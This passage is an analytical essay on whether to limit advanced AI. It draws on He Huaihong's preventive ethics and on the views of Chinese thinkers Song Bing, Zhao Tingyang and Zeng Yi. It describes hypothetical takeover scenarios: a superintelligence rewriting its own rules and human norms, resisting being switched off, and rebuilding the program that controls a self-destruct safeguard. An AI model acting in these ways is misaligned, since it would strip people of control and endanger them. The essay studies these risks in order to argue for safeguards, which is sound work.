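Kaplan's description of reinforcement learning complicates the contrast between limiting AI and aligning it. Developers use this stage of training to teach models to solve science problems and write code, but also to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Restricting it to limit a model's abilities could therefore leave the model less well aligned.

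Perplexity is also a flawed measure of superiority over people. Humans are poor at guessing the exact next token, and language models overtook them at it years ago. Perplexity is useful for comparing how well models predict text, but it doesn't measure how far they exceed a person at planning or persuasion. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. That test seems more important, and perplexity would then serve mainly as a warning that the next check is due.

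### Rivalry and lost benefits

He Huaihong's own account of war is probably the best argument against expecting limits to hold. A company or government that limits its AI while others do not faces the same pressure as an army that holds back against an unrestrained enemy. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued that shared rules are needed to keep cautious developers from falling behind.

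The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic gives a little reason for optimism, because two direct rivals published figures that companies rarely disclose, and did so within two weeks of each other. But publishing a curve is much easier than stopping at a point on it. As Constantin notes, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

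States are a harder case. OpenAI acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. He Huaihong's principle that a country should forgo a slight gain if it would do grave damage abroad does not help much, because no government will regard a lead in AI as slight. An appeal to self-interest is stronger, because a superintelligence that nobody controls would also threaten the country that built it. Rival countries could therefore both gain from a limit if each could verify that the other was keeping it. The appeal is much weaker where they disagree about the danger or cannot check compliance.

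The benefits a society would lose depend heavily on which limit it chooses. Keeping machines away from weapons would give up some military advantage but very little medical benefit. A cap on general ability would give up much more, because the same ability that makes a system dangerous may help it find a treatment or repair a security flaw. The case for preventive ethics is therefore clearest for limits on violence. A cap on general ability needs better evidence that the danger is near and that specialised systems could provide most of the benefits.

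### Assumptions from 2020

He Huaihong wrote his chapter for a discussion in which superintelligence was a fairly remote prospect. A report on one of the workshops behind the collection, the Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, described AI's applications as still very limited and treated as fact that AI could not then threaten human existence. The scientists at the workshop thought digital ethics was the most urgent issue. Song reported in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that many Chinese philosophers did not believe machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence.

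Those assumptions have not lasted. By late 2026 the companies building the most advanced systems were publicly discussing how far to let them exceed human ability. The remedy of keeping AI specialised has also become harder to apply. In 2020 most AI products did one thing, so the remedy largely meant leaving them as they were. It now means restricting general models that already exist and that developers use to build many narrow tools.

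In 2020, He Huaihong doubted that genetic scientists would restrain themselves enough, and that doubt has held up better. OpenAI has since offered to restrain itself if its competitors do the same, but it has not named anyone with the authority to make it stop.

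## Responses from Chinese reviewers and philosophers

Searches by title found no reviews of the book, but they covered little of the Chinese press, so reviews may well exist. In 2020, the Berggruen Institute publicized the collection that includes He Huaihong's chapter on AI, not this book.

Other Chinese thinkers have addressed the same dangers. They include Song Bing, who edited that collection, and two of its contributors, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the AI researcher Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. There is no sign that any of them was replying to He Huaihong's book in the works discussed here. The comparisons on AI are with the case for limits reconstructed from his ethics, not with his own chapter.

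### Why some philosophers are less alarmed

Song reports that existential risk from AI causes much less panic in China than in the West. She attributes this partly to Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, which do not place human beings at the top of the universe. In the *I Ching* (Book of Changes), an ancient classic that shaped both Confucianism and Daoism, humans belong with heaven and earth and can flourish only if they follow the laws of nature. The Daoist Zhuangzi taught that the universe and man were one. Buddhists regard humans as one of many kinds of sentient beings, all of them equal.

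Someone who thinks this way may find it less shocking that a machine could surpass people. Song points out that humans have always lived with beings more capable than themselves in some respects. Daoist teaching includes many immortals, so a digital being could be one more kind of super-being. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars have started to see AI as a possible companion or friend.

The comparisons with other creatures and with the immortals are not very reassuring, because people could outthink all the other creatures and have never had to compete with the immortals for land or electricity.

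One can also deny that humans are supreme and still think their extinction matters. A Buddhist who extends compassion to every sentient being includes people, and would object to a machine that killed them as strongly as He Huaihong would. The disagreement is narrower, over whether a machine has any claim against being limited. He Huaihong's bottom line concerns what people owe one another, so it gives a machine no such claim, but someone who regards AI as a companion might think it has one.

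The unity of humans and nature can even be a reason to limit AI. Song notes that AI is not a natural development, so respecting natural ways of life would mean guiding it and sometimes suppressing it, which she says many philosophers in China advocate. They could support the same restriction that He Huaihong would support to protect people, but their aim would be to protect a natural order that includes people.

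Song also credits Chinese culture with a high tolerance of uncertainty. In the *I Ching*, reality consists of constant change. Daoists value adapting to circumstances, and Buddhists regard the world people perceive as impermanent. In these views, change is normal and does not need correcting. She quotes the line "There is no situation without a way out" from Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary who translated the *I Ching*.

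Preventive ethics directly contradicts Wilhelm's remark, because its main premise is that some situations have no way out. Extinction is the clearest example, since somebody has to survive a change to adapt to it. Song's account of Confucianism is closer to He Huaihong's position. She describes a "humanistic dynamism" in which people anticipate and manage changes, which is roughly what he asked ethicists to do in 2020.

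It is hard to tell how much of the calm these traditions explain. Song gives no survey of opinion, and she acknowledges that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China. She also reports that many of the philosophers did not expect machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence, and this belief alone may account for much of the calm. Anyone calm for that reason would have to reconsider if the forecast began to look doubtful.

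All three traditions also emphasise self-cultivation, meaning constant work on one's own character. Song thinks humans may be the main problem, and that they will not create morally sound AI unless they become more reflective and responsible. She wants them to give up zero-sum competition, the drive to maximise wealth and unchecked individualism.

He Huaihong would probably agree with much of this, since he recommended daily moral practice after the Fan Meizhong affair. But his call for legal supervision of genetic engineering suggests that he would not rely on such practice. Self-cultivation would work only if almost everyone able to build a dangerous system took it up, while a law can also restrain people with no interest in improving themselves.

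In *Ideas for a Changing World*, a lecture at the University of Tokyo, Song (2025) made collective self-examination the first priority. She also classed AI systems as *wu* (物), a general word for things, including creatures, mountains and tools. She called them "active" *wu* because they can learn, store memories and make decisions. The eleventh-century philosopher Zhang Zai wrote that all people were his brothers and sisters and all things his companions. Song extended that companionship to AI and credited Yao Zhongqiu's chapter in the 2020 collection with the first analysis of the idea.

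Companionship is mainly about how people should treat machines, so it is compatible with limits meant to guard against what machines might do to people, just as people put leads on dogs they love. In the lecture, Song described machine intelligence as domain-specific and poor at transferring what it learns from one domain to another. This is harder to accept, because it fits a chess program much better than the general models companies now sell, which can write software, answer medical questions and plan a trip.

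Li Jianhua (2024), in *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, argues that even super AI will not overturn humanity's ethical world, because human relations, ethical laws and ethical orders belong exclusively to people. Song's philosophers are calm for nearly the opposite reason, which is that they don't see humans as so special.

Even if Li is right that morality is exclusively human, that does not make anyone safer, because a machine without morality could still cut off a city's electricity. But Li's view does fit He Huaihong's ethics on responsibility, because if only people can have duties, a developer cannot shift the blame for a disaster to a machine.

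### Zhao Tingyang and machine self-consciousness

Zhao Tingyang is much more worried. Responding to a lecture by the roboticist Chen Xiaoping at Peking University in December 2017, he asked whether people need AI to work for them or to think for them. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop*, he thought AI could provide the welfare people need, though their relationships with one another might suffer. He considered its use as a weapon the most dangerous threat, and said it required new boundaries and perhaps a worldwide agreement.

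Zhao comes closest to He Huaihong on this point. He Huaihong argued in 2005 that leaders must accept limits on the means they use in war. A ban on giving machines the power to use violence would satisfy both men.

Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises an essay in which Zhao listed self-driving cars, unemployment, alienation between people, and AI weapons as near-term worries, and treated superintelligence as a longer-term existential risk. The title compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made that risk widely known.

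Zhao developed the argument in a 2022 book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能的神话或悲歌). Zhou explains in a review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, that Zhao thinks the danger would come from a machine that became conscious of itself and acquired free will, not from what AI can currently do. Zhao thinks present systems are still Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer following fixed rules, and lack subjectivity.

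Such a machine could reflect on its own rules and change them. It could also rewrite the norms of human society to suit its needs. Zhao adds that it might invent its own universal language, equivalent to human natural language, and use it to reinterpret and rebuild every other program. People might then cease to exist, which Zhao calls "de-existence".

The case for limiting machine power does not depend on self-consciousness. If the defence ministry's drone-directing agent had no inner life, then on Zhao's account it would be a dangerous weapon but not yet the kind of machine that threatens human existence. A capability limit would still apply to it. A rule that took effect only once a machine was conscious would also be very hard to apply, because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.

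But Zhao might mean something more modest by "self-consciousness." Most of his argument depends only on a machine being able to examine and alter its own program, whether or not it feels anything. Developers can test for that ability. Jared Kaplan's closely related worry about recursive self-improvement doesn't require a theory of consciousness. If this is what Zhao means, he disagrees much less with supporters of capability limits.

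One of Zhao's safeguards is a kind of self-destruction bomb, which would go off if an AI system tried to modify its own programming. This is close to a capability limit, since it would work the same way whether the system's aims were kind or cruel. But by Zhao's own argument about a universal language, a machine could reinterpret and rebuild every program, presumably including the one that controls the bomb. The bomb would need to be physically separate from the machine and destroy every copy of the AI system.

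Another of his conditions is boundless energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and a superintelligence would not have to compete for it. This condition depends much more on the machine's goals. Plentiful energy would remove one reason for conflict, but a machine might still compete for land or metals, or resist being switched off. A supporter of limits would not want human survival to depend on guessing which resource the machine would seek.

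Zhao proposes a political remedy, a *Tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven") system, which is a world order that excludes no one and serves the shared interests of people from different cultures. He thinks only such a system could manage the risks of technology, because the world needs a way to control capital and power. Zhou thinks a significant application of this system would be a global authority that could limit any high-risk behaviour.

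In his 2005 article, He Huaihong left separate states in place and appealed to their leaders, whereas Zhao wants an authority above the states. He Huaihong's own account of war supports Zhao's position, because a common authority could make both sides hold back at the same time, and separate moral appeals may not.

A *Tianxia* system has two serious problems, though. States would have to create it before superintelligence arrived, and they have not agreed on much smaller things. It would also need a great deal of power to stop a determined government, and someone would have to make sure it used that power well. He Huaihong's requirement that people be heard as equals in a television debate would also apply to a world authority.

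### Zeng Yi and machine morality

Zeng Yi's chapter in the 2020 collection was titled "Building a Harmonious Society of Humans and Artificial Intelligence". By February 2026 he was urging developers to slow down, in an interview with the *People's Daily* commentator Peng Fei. The interview took place some months after an open letter called for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) includes extracts from it.

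Zeng expects superintelligence to surpass people in every respect and develop its own consciousness, and he thinks many of its thoughts would be incomprehensible to humans. It might be "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent", and nobody knows which. Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could become catastrophic, because its abilities would amplify the error.

Zeng wants safety to come first, and says developers should not lower safeguards for fear of making a model less capable. Zeng separates the long-term problem of superintelligence from leaks of private data and disinformation, which developers can handle by attacking a system, repairing its defences and testing it again. That method works when people can recover from a failure, but he fears that superintelligence could lead to a situation that society could not reverse.

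Zeng agrees most clearly with He Huaihong's preventive ethics in fearing irreversible harm. Zeng also shares the reconstructed argument's premise that people cannot be sure what a superintelligence would aim at.

They differ over the remedy. Developers teach models human values largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Zeng thinks this will probably fail with superintelligence. A likely reason is that people cannot sensibly judge what they do not understand. But he does not conclude that developers should cap the machine's abilities. His ideal is a machine that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, so that it has its own morality and does more than follow external rules.

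This argument has some merit, because rules written in advance will miss some cases, and a machine that cared about people might handle them better than one that only obeyed. He Huaihong made a similar point about human habits in the Fan Meizhong case.

But a morality that a machine develops by itself is harder to check than one that people try to teach it. If the machine's thoughts are largely incomprehensible, its developers may not be able to tell real empathy from a good imitation. They would then have to trust the machine's character, which capability limits are meant to make unnecessary.

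Altruism is also a much higher standard than the minimum He Huaihong sets for people. That minimum might be too low for a machine far more powerful than its makers, since the machine could follow the rule against killing and still leave people with no say in their own future. But an altruistic machine could also leave them with no say, by overruling every choice it judged bad for them. Zeng's proposal would also need He Huaihong's duty to hear people as equals.

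Zeng's reasons also seem to support stronger advice than slowing down "a bit." If the main method of alignment will probably fail and the result could be irreversible, developers should arguably stop short of superintelligence until they have a better method. Slowing down gives them more time to find one, but doesn't require them to find it before they continue.

Zeng wants an effective international institution to coordinate AI oversight and ensure AI's safety. He thinks that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everybody will require cooperation. He calls for further work on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to set up. He believes countries with advanced AI have a greater obligation to prevent reckless development.

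He Huaihong likewise emphasized the duties of political leaders. Zeng's institution would be much easier to create than Zhao's *Tianxia* system, because governments could join it without giving up their independence. But unless they gave it some enforcement power, a government that thought it was about to win the race could ignore it.
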